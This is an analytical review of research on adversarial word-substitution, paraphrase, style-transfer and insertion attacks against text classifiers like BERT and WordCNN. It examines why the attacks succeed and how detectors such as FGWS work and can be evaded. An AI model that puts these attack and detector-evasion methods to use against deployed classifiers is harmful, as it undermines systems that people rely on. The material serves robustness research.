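| Attacker | Fall in successes | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Genetic attack | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| BAE | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 2.5 |
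| PSO | 2.4 | no failures |

Successful and failed attacks showed no statistically significant difference in how much they lowered word frequency. The TextFooler comparison is weak evidence because that attack failed on only one review, but the other three comparisons include many failures. People barely used rarer words, yet they fooled RoBERTa more often than BAE or the genetic attack did. TextFooler and PSO lowered frequency the most and also succeeded the most, but they differ from the other attacks in candidates, constraints and number of queries as well, which may explain their success.

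Hauser and colleagues calculated the median number of times that replaced words and their substitutes occur in BERT's fine-tuning data. They also checked how often a word's relative frequency was highest in the text's correct class.

| Dataset | Attack | Median count | Share most frequent in the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 736 → 18 | 67% → 25% |
| AG News | PWWS | 889 → 24 | 60% → 16% |
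| AG News | BERT-Attack | 585 → 344 | 66% → 23% |
| AG News | BAE | 617 → 4 | 53% → 9% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 4,240 → 19 | 73% → 45% |
| Yelp | PWWS | 5,715 → 13 | 75% → 34% |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 4,521 → 3,398 | 75% → 36% |
| Yelp | BAE | 4,601 → 44 | 76% → 42% |

An attack on BERT can do well without rare words. BERT-Attack mostly inserted common words, and its success rates of 79% on AG News and 93% on Yelp are close to TextFooler's 85% and 90%. BAE inserted the rarest words on AG News and had the lowest success rate, 14%, though its strict sentence-similarity rule may account for that. Hauser and colleagues suggest that BERT-Attack's loose constraints allow more effective substitutions, while attacks confined to close synonyms have to use words unfamiliar to the classifier. But readers rated only 7% of BERT-Attack's substitutions as preserving the meaning, so some of its successes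 with common words may not be errors by BERT.

The last column suggests a rival explanation, based on which words go with which label. In all four attacks, most of the replaced words were most frequent in the correct class, and most of the substitutes were not. A word with no tie to any class would be most frequent in the correct one about 25% of the time on AG News, which has four classes, and 50% on Yelp. On Yelp, the figure for BERT-Attack's substitutes is 36%, well below chance, so they lean towards the wrong label. On AG News it is 23%, close to chance, which suggests that losing the original topic word mattered more than the new word's tie to another class. Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised if such swaps fooled a model that merely counts words.

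Most rare synonyms are harmless. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found that 89.9% of the sets of possible substitutions it examined for BERT on IMDB contained adversarial examples, but that they made up a very small proportion of each set. If nearly all synonyms are rarer than the original word and very few combinations of them fool BERT, an attack must select for something besides rarity.

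### Swapping rare words back

Mozes and colleagues also used word frequency to detect altered texts, in a method called frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS). It works as follows:

1. Mark every word whose log frequency in the training data is below a threshold δ.
2. For each marked word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among pre-trained word vectors, and pick the one with the highest frequency.
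3. Replace the marked word if the new word is commoner, which turns the text X into X′.
4. Run the victim on both versions. If y is the label it gave to X, flag the text as adversarial when f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

Here f(X)_y is the attacked classifier's confidence in the label y. Mozes and colleagues set γ so that the method flagged at most 10% of the unaltered validation texts.

In one example, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa rated negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa again rated it positive, with 99.9% confidence. On IMDB, FGWS detected 76.4% of the successful PWWS attacks on RoBERTa, with a false alarm rate of 9.3%. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the altered reviews from 41.0% to 75.4%, and the CNN's from 10.2% to 70.2%.

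A simpler method replaced only the words missing from the training data, each with a random related word. It raised the CNN's accuracy from 10.2% to only 27.4%. Most of the full method's improvement therefore came either from replacing words that were rare but present in the training data or from choosing the most common substitute.

Less targeted repairs also fix the label, so the fact that removing rare words fixes it doesn't show that rare words caused the errors. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) make 25 copies of a text, replace 60% of the words in each copy (80% on IMDB) with random synonyms, exempting only very common words, and add up the victim model's scores for each label. If the label with the highest total differs from the original prediction, they flag the text and use that label instead. The table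 gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five attacks.

| Victim and dataset | No detector | FGWS | Random synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, AG News | 36.8 | 77.1 | 86.0 |
| BERT, AG News | 65.2 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| WordCNN, IMDB | 5.7 | 68.9 | 80.3 |
| BERT, IMDB | 14.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |

(The paper prints 92.8 for BERT on AG News with random synonyms, but the five results average 91.7.)

Wang and colleagues argue that the substituted words in an adversarial text work together, so disturbing some of them breaks the attack. Replacing a random 40% of the words with an "unknown word" token restored the correct label for about half of the AG News texts on which TextFooler had fooled WordCNN. Adversarial texts are fragile, perhaps because most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so a repair can work without showing what was wrong with the text. The frequency rule may simply be an efficient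 way to find the words that the attack changed.

Wang and colleagues then let the attacks query WordCNN and the FGWS detector together, so that swapping in a rare word would often achieve nothing. Accuracy on AG News was only 5 to 16 points higher with FGWS than without a detector. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks switched to more common words, though the attacks may also have exploited bad replacements made by FGWS. Mozes and colleagues had run a more direct test that required substitutes to be as frequent as the original words. The attacks became much weaker, but this rule also left them with fewer candidates, which would weaken them anyway.

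Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, independently tested FGWS on BERT using AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Dataset | PWWS | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.8 | 87.1 | 78.4 | 70.9 |
| AG News | 90.8 | 84.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 |

Yoo and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the right to subtler attacks that rely less on rare words. This explanation is plausible for TFAdjusted, which often changes only a word's ending. For BAE on AG News, it seems inconsistent with Hauser and colleagues' median count of 4. Some of BAE's substitutes are fragments of words, such as "inger" for "earlier" and "udge" for "put" in the 2022 analysis, and the detector may not find a more common synonym for a fragment.

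### From words to word sequences

A familiar word can still appear in an unfamiliar phrase. Lu and colleagues therefore extended the hypothesis to n-grams. If φ(g) is the number of times the n-gram g occurs in the training set, the n-gram frequency of a text X with L words is the average over all its n-grams:

Φₙ(X) = (1 / (L − n + 1)) Σ φ(gᵢ)

An altered text X′ shows n-gram frequency descent if Φₙ(X′) < Φₙ(X).

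In their example, an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in a review doubting that small children "will be impressed by this tired retread". The new word is more common in the training data, where "stunning" occurs 22 times and "impressed" 6 times, so the average word frequency of the 16-word sentence rises by (22 − 6)/16 = 1. But the new word pairs, "be stunning" and "stunning by", never occur in the training data, while the two pairs they replaced occur once and four times. The average frequency of the sentence's 15 word pairs therefore falls by (1 + 4)/15 = 0.33.

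Lu and colleagues ran six attacks (the genetic attack, PWWS, TextFooler, PSO, local search and HotFlip) on a CNN, a recurrent network and BERT, using 1,000 test texts from IMDB and AG News. They then sorted the successful examples by how the attack changed their n-gram frequency.

| Change in frequency | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 91.27% | 93.51% | 87.29% | 72.56% |
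| Unchanged | 0.75% | 2.58% | 10.55% | 26.24% |
| Higher | 7.98% | 3.92% | 2.17% | 1.21% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that attacks tend strongly towards rarer sequences, most of all for pairs. But their table covers only successful examples, and they don't give the same shares for random or failed edits. The invented synonym group above already produced 95% for single words. For longer sequences, a fall in frequency is close to automatic, because people wrote the original phrase, so it has some chance of occurring in the training set, whereas a phrase with one word swapped usually doesn't occur there. When it doesn't, the count drops to zero, or stays at zero if the original phrase was also unseen, as in about 97% of the unchanged cases.

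Among substitutions that change a phrase's frequency, the share that lower it rises with n, from 92% for single words to 96% for pairs, 98% for triples and just over 98% for runs of four. The share appears to peak at pairs when unchanged cases are included because longer phrases are more often missing from the training data to begin with. Lu and colleagues observe, when discussing training, that for larger n most substitutions lower the frequency and the choice of substitution becomes nearly random.

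Averaging raw word counts also biases the comparison toward finding a fall in frequency. Suppose an attack replaces one word that occurs 5,000 times with one that occurs 4,000 times, and four words that each occur 50 times with words that each occur 250 times. The total falls by 200, so the average falls, even though four of the five new words are more common than the ones they replaced. Mozes and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce this problem.

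### Random edits that lower or raise frequency

As a control, Lu and colleagues used random substitutions to make two versions of each IMDB test review, one with a lower n-gram frequency and one with a higher frequency. The CNN's confidence in the correct label was about the same on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals, but lower on the lower-frequency versions. No attack had selected these edits for their effect on the CNN, so this is better evidence than the 90% figures that frequency itself matters.

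However, the two sets of edits probably differ in more than frequency. Lowering a text's frequency requires replacing fairly common words, while raising it requires replacing fairly rare ones. A CNN has learned more from common words, so losing them may reduce its confidence, whatever replaces them. Comparing substitutes of different rarity for the same original word would avoid this problem. The experiment also reports confidence over whole sets of reviews, and a moderate loss of confidence is far less severe than the near-total failure that a real attack causes.

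### Training on rare sequences

If rare sequences make a classifier vulnerable, training on them should make it more robust. Lu and colleagues modified an existing form of adversarial training that represents each word as a weighted mixture of its synonyms' vectors. The usual method uses the gradient to shift the weights towards mixtures that increase the classifier's error. Their variants skip the gradient in this step and shift the weights towards synonyms that make the text's words or word pairs rarer.

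| Training | Accuracy under attack, IMDB | Accuracy under attack, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.7% | 59.1% |
| Gradient-based | 68.2% | 86.1% |
| Towards rarer words | 67.8% | 84.4% |
| Towards rarer pairs | 69.3% | 85.5% |

These figures are averages over three attacks and the three classifiers. Frequency worked about as well as the gradient. The CNN's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 88.7% to 87.6% with rarer pairs and to 83.8% with the gradient. Pairs beat single words in all 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, though often by less than a point.

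The result is weak evidence that frequency caused the gain. All three methods teach the classifier to treat a word and its synonyms alike, which could account for most of the gain, and the table has no row for mixtures with random weights. Hauser and colleagues retrained BERT on texts with substitutes chosen for low similarity to the original word, ignoring frequency, and TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. In a separate experiment on AG News, Lu and colleagues added altered copies of the training texts and found some evidence of an extra benefit from frequency. Robustness to PWWS was best when the copies had rarer word pairs, and it declined towards the level of random copies as the sequences got longer.

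### Whether a word pair is content or structure

A word pair can be rare because one of its words is rare, which is a matter of content, or because two common words don't normally go together, which can be a matter of structure. For example, "stunning by" is absent from the training data because it is ungrammatical. English speakers say "impressed by" but not "stunning by".

Lu and colleagues found a lower word frequency in 91.27% of the examples and a lower pair frequency in 93.51%, so at least about 85% had both. At most 9% had rarer pairs without rarer words, as in the "stunning" example. In the great majority of cases, rare words could be making the pairs rare, so the study gives little independent evidence for a structural effect.

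A better measure would compare each pair's count with the count expected from the frequencies of its two words, much as pointwise mutual information compares a word's count in a class with the count expected by chance. If the pairs produced by successful edits fell further below their expected counts than those produced by failed edits with equally rare words, the arrangement of words would be contributing to success beyond the rarity of the words themselves. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Mozes and colleagues made that comparison.

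### Rare pieces of words in BERT

BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so replacing a common word with a rare one may replace one well-trained token with several pieces that BERT has seldom processed together.

Li, Ma and colleagues, who introduced BERT-Attack, found that it succeeded less often and changed a larger share of each text when it skipped words that BERT splits into pieces. But this finding concerns the words an attack removes, not the ones it inserts, and any limit on which words an attack can target would weaken it.

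Spelling errors differ from word substitutions, but they also give BERT unusual word pieces. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the example of "robustness", which BERT splits into "robust" and "ness", while the misspelling "robustnesss" gains a third piece, "s". The paper added typos to short film reviews from the SST dataset, choosing the words to misspell in different ways. BERT's accuracy on the original reviews was 92.9%.

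| Typos per review | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

One typo in the most influential word lowered BERT's score by 24 points, while one in the least influential word lowered it by about one point. Ten typos in unimportant words did less harm than one in an important word. These differences suggest that unfamiliar word pieces alone are not enough to mislead BERT. Typos may harm BERT mainly by removing a word it relied on, as deletion would. Replacing the same words with equally wrong but common tokens would show how much the rare pieces add.

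## Word order, syntax and writing style

Word-substitution attacks keep a text's word order, so their success is weak evidence of whether BERT or WordCNN depends on structure. To study structure, some researchers shuffle the words of a sentence and check whether the classifier changes its label. Others rewrite a sentence with a different syntax or style, or add phrases to it, and look for versions that the classifier gets wrong. The results seem to conflict, because classifiers usually keep their label when the words are in random order but misclassify many paraphrases.

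### Shuffling the words

*ShufText* (Taware, Varat and colleagues, 2021) trained a word-level CNN and the larger, 24-layer BERT on SST-2 film reviews and TREC questions. It then randomly shuffled the words in the test sentences that each classifier had labelled correctly and ran the classifier again. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) did the same with the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a much smaller variant of BERT. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) shuffled sentences until no two adjacent words from the original were still side by side, and counted how often RoBERTa repeated its first prediction, right or wrong.

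| Study | Classifier | Task | Labels kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taware and colleagues | CNN | Film reviews | 93.3% |
| Taware and colleagues | BERT (24 layers) | Film reviews | 83.0% |
| Pham and colleagues | Average of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT | Film reviews | 84.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues | RoBERTa | Film reviews | 84.8% |
| Taware and colleagues | CNN | Question types | 85.8% |
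| Taware and colleagues | BERT (24 layers) | Question types | 66.5% |

Pham and colleagues found that BERT and its relatives kept 84.0% of their labels when reviews were shuffled. A classifier that guessed would keep about 50%, so the models lost about a third of what they could have lost. The share kept rose to 90.6% when the shuffling moved intact runs of three words. Some of the loss therefore comes from separating neighbouring words and some from changing the order of the sentence as a whole.

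The CNN's higher figures fit its design, which captures word order only within a filter's short window. Swapping the two halves of a 20-word review changes only the windows that span the join, leaving 16 of 18 three-word windows and 12 of 16 five-word windows intact. Random shuffling breaks up nearly every window, yet the CNN still kept 93% of its labels. Its filters must have responded mostly to single words on this task, even though they could have learned phrases.

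The two classifiers' percentages of labels kept after shuffling are not directly comparable, because each classifier was tested only on sentences it had classified correctly. Multiplying each percentage by the classifier's accuracy on unaltered text gives a fairer comparison. On film reviews, BERT's lead over the CNN shrinks from 92.5% against 79.5% on unaltered text to about 77% against 74% on shuffled text. On shuffled questions, BERT falls behind, at 63% against 73%. The true figures for shuffled text are somewhat higher, because shuffling also corrects some wrong labels. Much of BERT's advantage on ordinary text therefore seems to depend on word order.

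BERT can also learn to recognise shuffled text. When Taware and colleagues retrained the classifiers with an extra label for shuffled text, BERT gave that label to 98% of the shuffled reviews and the CNN to only 61%. So when BERT gives a shuffled review the same label as the original, it is probably because the task seldom requires word order.

### Sentiment, question types and topics

Shuffling words hurts question classification more than sentiment classification, because reordering a question can change its type. The answer to "What city did the king name?" is a place, while the answer to "What king did the city name?" is a person, though both questions contain the same words. AG News would probably be closer to sentiment than to questions, because a news item's topic words are the same in any order, but this is a guess, since none of these studies shuffled news items.

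Other tasks depend much more on word order. Pham and colleagues also tested CoLA, a benchmark in which the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Accuracy on shuffled sentences was 50.7%, which is chance level.

Training experiments also suggest that sentiment classification depends little on word order. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled SST-2 reviews, and it labelled 92.0% of normal reviews correctly, compared with 94.0% after normal training. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) also reports accuracy above 80% on SST-2 after fine-tuning on shuffled text. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to detect sentences in which two words had been swapped. The resulting classifier kept its label less often when words were shuffled (77.0% instead of 84.3%), but its average accuracy on SST-2 did not improve.

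Pham and colleagues suspected that single words decide many of these labels. They took the reviews that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five random shuffles of their words, used LIME to find the most influential word in each, and looked it up in a list of positive and negative words. When the word was positive, the review was always positive, and when it was negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that one such word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2 reviews.

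That estimate is on the high side. About 65% of the reviews survived all five shuffles, and the list contained only 57% of their top words, so the evidence directly covers about 37% of all the reviews. Choosing reviews that survive shuffling also favours those with one strong sentiment word. Still, 37% is a large share for a method that ignores the rest of the sentence.

It is disputed whether a classifier is wrong to keep its label on an altered text. Crowdworkers judged 94% of Gupta and colleagues' shuffled sentences meaningless. Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable classifier should therefore guess, with low confidence, but RoBERTa's average confidence on the altered reviews was 99%. However, a reader who sees "'s thrilling film are performances the" could reasonably guess that the review is positive, so a shuffled review may well still have a correct label. Gupta and colleagues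 asked people to label altered texts only on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the answers were close to chance.

### Rewriting the syntax

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) built SCPN, a network that paraphrases a sentence to fit a given syntactic pattern, such as a prepositional phrase followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. SCPN's training data came from a corpus of over 50 million paraphrase pairs, which were created by machine-translating Czech sentences back into English and then labelled by syntax with a parser.

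They then attacked a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, on short film reviews. For each review they generated paraphrases in ten patterns and discarded those that strayed too far from the original. A review counted as broken if the network labelled the original correctly but mislabelled at least one paraphrase. For comparison, they translated the same reviews into Czech and back and took the ten most probable results, which mostly kept the syntax and changed a few words. For each method, three crowdworkers labelled each of 100 altered reviews.

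| Method | Reviews broken | Altered reviews that kept the correct label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | About 32% |
| Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | About 14% |

The gap may be weaker evidence for syntax than it looks, because the two methods may not have had equal chances. The ten most probable translations of a sentence tend to be near-copies of one another, while ten syntactic patterns give ten quite different sentences. SCPN may have broken more reviews partly because its attempts were more varied. It also didn't fully control the syntax, since only about half of its paraphrases matched the requested pattern in a separate test.

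### Rewriting the style

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested both SCPN and a new attack against BERT. The new attack uses style transfer, which rewrites a sentence in another style while trying to keep its meaning. It first paraphrases the sentence into neutral wording and then rewrites it in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, Romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. The attack tries these versions on BERT one by one and, among those BERT misclassifies, keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. If BERT misclassifies none of them, the attack generates new versions, up to a limit of 50 queries.

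| Benchmark | SCPN's success rate | Style transfer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 52.8% | 91.5% |
| AG News | 33.0% | 58.4% |
| Hate speech | 6.6% | 51.3% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that both attacks did worse on hate speech because the classifier relies mainly on abusive words, which are hard to remove by paraphrasing. If so, BERT resists changes of syntax and style when the words it relies on stay in place, which supports the content explanation.

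Qi and colleagues had annotators compare 200 altered film reviews per attack with the originals. The annotators judged that only 49.5% of the style-transfer examples and 43% of SCPN's had kept their sentiment. The check didn't cover news or hate speech. If those samples represent the attacks on BERT, the success rates on SST-2 are about 45% and 23% when counting only examples that kept their sentiment. Qi and colleagues had chosen their style-transfer system partly because it was supposed to preserve sentiment. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), which is about attacks that tamper with training data, also suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's true label.

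SCPN's examples kept their label far more often in Iyyer and colleagues' study (77%) than in this one (43%). Different annotator instructions may explain some of the gap, and so could the choice of victim model. A paraphraser sometimes changes a text's meaning by accident, and an accurate classifier will then correctly change its label. An attack that keeps generating paraphrases until the label changes will select these cases, and they make up a larger share of its apparent successes when the classifier is more accurate.

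Allowing many attempts per review also inflates the reported success rate. If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of fooling BERT, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The real average chance is higher than 5% because some reviews are much easier to flip than others, but a success rate of 91.5% doesn't mean that BERT fails on most restyled reviews.

### Adding modifiers

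*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original words in place and inserts new phrases. It parses each sentence to find parts that can take a modifier, such as a noun phrase that could be followed by "whom I interviewed". The modifier may be an adverb phrase, a prepositional phrase, an appositive (a second noun phrase that renames the first) or a clause. A generative model proposes modifiers, and the attack searches for those that most reduce the classifier's score for the correct label. On IMDB it could insert up to five modifiers. When several versions fool the classifier, the attack keeps the one that a language model scores as most fluent.

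The table gives accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The third victim is a CNN-based classifier that its designers had trained to resist word substitutions.

| Victim | Before | After inserted modifiers | After TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 90.0% | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| BERT | 92.0% | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| CNN trained against substitutions | 79.3% | 6.6% | 10.0% |

Successful attacks on BERT lengthened reviews from 257 words to 291 on average. The extra length alone probably did not cause the misclassifications, since BERT labelled 87.9% of naturally longer reviews correctly. Readers chose the original label for 84.5% of the altered reviews, compared with 88.0% of the originals and 84.0% of TextFooler's versions, so most of the altered reviews seem to be valid adversarial examples.

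In the third row, training against substitutions helped against TextFooler but not against inserted phrases. Shao and colleagues also found that training against one attack barely helped against the other on SNLI, the sentence-pair task. Retraining a classifier on 80,000 TextFooler examples raised its accuracy under inserted modifiers only from 23.8% to 24.1%, and retraining on examples with modifiers raised its accuracy under TextFooler only from 2.9% to 3.1%.

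Inserted modifiers therefore exploit something that substitutions miss, but it may not be syntax. On SNLI, Shao and colleagues also attacked a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, and its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 21.4%. The added words were enough to cause this drop, since the classifier has no access to syntax. BERT might also respond to the new syntax, but its result alone can't show this.

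### Why a classifier can ignore shuffling and fail on paraphrases

The results conflict most for recurrent networks. One of Taware and colleagues' recurrent networks gave 92% of film reviews the same label after their words were shuffled, while Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrases changed a similar network's prediction for 42% of the film reviews they tried. The main explanation is that paraphrasing changes some of the words, while shuffling only reorders them.

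One of SCPN's successful paraphrases changes more than syntax. The original review called a film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style". The paraphrase begins "so he 's filmed in a natural, unforced style" and drops "moody" and "heartbreaking". Another paraphrase comes much closer to a pure change of syntax. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", where the only new word is "the". Iyyer and colleagues' success rate counts both kinds of paraphrase.

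Qi and colleagues define style as common patterns of word choice and syntax, so changing the style partly means changing the words. In the one example they print in all five styles, the original calls a film an "eye-opener", and BERT's label changes only for the tweet version. The other four versions add the word "great", while the tweet version has "no idea" instead. The presence of a single sentiment word would explain this result as well as the effect of style that the example is supposed to illustrate.

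The studies also count failures differently. The shuffling figures are averages over random orders, while a paraphrase attack succeeds if any one of its ten or fifty attempts does. Pham and colleagues' RoBERTa kept the same label for about 84% of reviews after a single shuffle, but for only about 65% through all five shuffles. With five attempts, shuffling could therefore have changed the label of up to about a third of the reviews. That is closer to SCPN's 42%, although a shuffled sentence would hardly count as a valid adversarial example.

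*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) comes nearest to changing only the syntax. The study gave the words of each SST-2 review, without their order, to a search algorithm that used the language model GPT-2 to find a likely order for them. A fine-tuned BERT correctly labelled 91.9% of the original reviews, 80.7% of the randomly ordered ones and 86.0% of those the algorithm had ordered. Putting the same words in a more natural order therefore recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

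The study concludes that the words alone account for at least 94% of BERT's accuracy on this task (86.0/91.9). Both accuracy figures include the 50% that guessing would achieve. Subtracting that from each lowers the share to about 86%.

The remaining loss of six points is an upper estimate of how often a fluent new order misleads BERT, because some new orders change the meaning. Reordering one Wikipedia sentence turned an essay by Mao that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin into an essay by Marx and Lenin that furthered a thesis of Mao. Moving a "not" in a review could likewise reverse the correct label. Human raters compared the reordered sentences with the originals only for Wikipedia text, so it isn't clear how often this happened in the reviews. However, the algorithm did not look for orders that would fool BERT, so an attack that tried many orders for each review would find more failures.

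| Type of experiment | Words | Order and syntax | Effect it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffling | Same | Random | Word order, on text that is no longer valid |
| Reordering with GPT-2 | Same | New, mostly fluent | Word order, where the meaning survives |
| Word substitution, as in TextFooler | Some new | Mostly the same | Word choice, apart from grammatical errors |
| SCPN and style transfer | Many new | New | Neither |
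| Inserted modifiers | All the old words and some new ones | Expanded | Word choice, if the victim ignores order |

More recent attacks still don't separate the effect of syntax from that of word choice. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes a 2024 attack that uses style transfer to generate more versions of a text to search, which changes words and syntax together. GAversary and OASIS, both from 2026, can't reorder words.

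### Separating syntax from word choice

A direct test would give each review four versions, as in this invented extension of Iyyer and colleagues' example.

| | Original words | New words |
|---|---|---|
| **Original syntax** | There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer | There is no joy in seeing a kid suffer |
| **New syntax** | In watching a child suffer, there is no pleasure | In seeing a kid suffer, there is no joy |

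The same attack would then run three times on the same reviews, changing only the syntax, only the words, or both. If changing both flipped barely more labels than changing only the words, word choice would explain the success of paraphrase attacks. If changing only the syntax flipped many labels while readers still gave the reviews their original labels, the classifier would have a structural weakness that TextFooler and similar attacks can't exploit.

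Each condition would need the same number of candidates per review. A sentence may have thousands of synonym combinations but only a handful of natural reorderings, so an unrestricted search would favour synonym changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The versions should also be about equally fluent, since an awkward reordering adds rare word pairs that might mislead a classifier on their own.

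Readers would have to label every version, including those that keep all the original words, because changing the order can change the sentiment. "The cast is superb but the story is clumsy" sounds less favourable than "The story is clumsy but the cast is superb", so a classifier that gives them different labels may be right.

WordCNN would be a useful check on the method. Moving whole phrases changes only the word windows that span the joins between phrases, so for most reviews of ordinary length, a change of syntax alone should rarely flip WordCNN's label. If the method flipped WordCNN's labels as often as BERT's, the rewritten sentences would probably differ from the originals in more than syntax, for example in small words such as "the" or "by" that the new construction requires.

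## Text length, uncertainty and training data

The length of a text, the classifier's confidence about that text, and the classifier's training data might each explain why some texts are easier to attack than others. Length can't explain why one edit works and another fails, because word-substitution attacks hardly change it.

### Share of words and number of words

IMDB reviews look about four times easier to attack than MR reviews when measured by the share of words that TextFooler changed to fool WordCNN, but they were harder when measured by the number of words changed.

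The table gives both measures for all five classification datasets that Jin and colleagues used. The fifth, Fake News, involves telling real news articles from fake ones. The word counts are approximate because each is the average share multiplied by the average length.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Changed to fool WordCNN | Changed to fool BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 14.3%, or 2.9 words | 16.7%, or 3.3 words |
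| AG News | 43 | 15.2%, or 6.5 words | 22.0%, or 9.5 words |
| Yelp | 152 | 8.3%, or 13 words | 13.9%, or 21 words |
| IMDB | 215 | 3.5%, or 7.5 words | 6.1%, or 13 words |
| Fake News | 885 | 11.0%, or 97 words | 11.7%, or 104 words |

IMDB reviews are about eleven times as long as MR reviews, but TextFooler changed only 2.6 times as many words to fool WordCNN and four times as many to fool BERT. The other datasets fit this pattern less well. AG News items are twice as long as MR reviews, but TextFooler changed a larger share of their words. Yelp reviews are shorter than IMDB reviews, but TextFooler changed more words in them.

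TextFooler made about 100 edits to each Fake News article, and its success rates on this dataset (84% against WordCNN and 80% against BERT) were its lowest of the five. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real article fake but much harder to make it label a fake article real, so an article's class seems to matter as well as its length.

### More places to edit, but more evidence to overcome

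An attack can change a review's predicted label by weakening the evidence for the correct label or by creating evidence for a wrong one. Weakening the evidence is harder in a long review, which can contain several phrases that support the correct label. If three phrases all score about 4.0 on the toy WordCNN's praise filter, replacing a word in one of them leaves the maximum at about 4.0, so the attack has to damage all three to lower it.

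Creating evidence, however, is easier in a long review. One new phrase may be enough if it scores much higher on the complaint filter than anything else in the text. A 215-word review has 213 three-word windows where such a phrase could appear, compared with 18 in a 20-word review. This could be why WordCNN mislabelled every IMDB review after so few edits, though Jin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

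Li and colleagues, who built TextBugger, tested the effect of text length by attacking three commercial sentiment services with documents of up to 200 words, so their results may not carry over to BERT or WordCNN. The success rate hardly changed with length. The number of changed words tended to rise with length on two of the services and barely changed on the third.

TextBugger first finds the sentences that most influence the classifier, then edits words in them. On one service, the total length of the edited sentences rose sharply until documents reached about 60 words and then levelled off. Li and colleagues observe that most sentences in an opinionated text describe facts and only a few carry the main opinion. If so, a longer review adds mostly sentences that an attack can ignore, which would explain why the number of edits grows more slowly than the text.

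### Length mixed up with other differences

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, limited the number of words an attack could change rather than the share of words. They attacked a recurrent network with attention on one-sentence film reviews and on two sets of Yelp reviews, with at most 50 and 200 tokens per review. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent before the attack and after an attack limited to one word.

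| Dataset | Average length in words | Training texts | Before | After TextFooler | After HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 22 | 8,000 | 78.8 | 49.9 | 30.1 |
| Short Yelp reviews | 34 | 407,000 | 96.8 | 86.5 | 92.5 |
| Longer Yelp reviews | 82 | 2 million | 97.9 | 93.8 | 90.8 |

Changing one word did by far the most damage when the texts were shortest, as with the film reviews. But the film-review classifier also learned from far fewer texts and was less accurate before the attack, so it probably classified many reviews correctly by only a narrow margin. Xu and colleagues add that restaurant reviewers tend to use clear words like "awesome" and "awful", while film reviewers are more ambiguous.

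On the two Yelp datasets, which are more alike, HotFlip did more damage on the longer reviews and TextFooler did less. Xu and colleagues think length helps both attacks, because a longer text is more likely to contain a vulnerable spot. They base this on the quality of the altered texts at similar levels of accuracy, but TextFooler's altered versions of the longer reviews were only slightly closer to the originals than those of the shorter reviews, and were less fluent. A third attack also did worse on the longer reviews, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the training set being larger. It was five times as large for the longer reviews, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of training data.

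Length also seems to matter on the misinformation benchmarks in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. On news articles, the longest texts, BeamAttack changed only 4.8% of the words, or about 15 words in an article of average length (about 314 words). The paper's discussion gives the average length as 1,972 words, but its dataset statistics show that this is the number of characters.

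However, the share was also low on fact-checking claims, which average 47 words, and higher on both COVID-19 posts of similar length (43 words) and rumour threads three times as long (146 words). The study describes the news and fact-checking tasks as simpler, so the task may matter more than the length.

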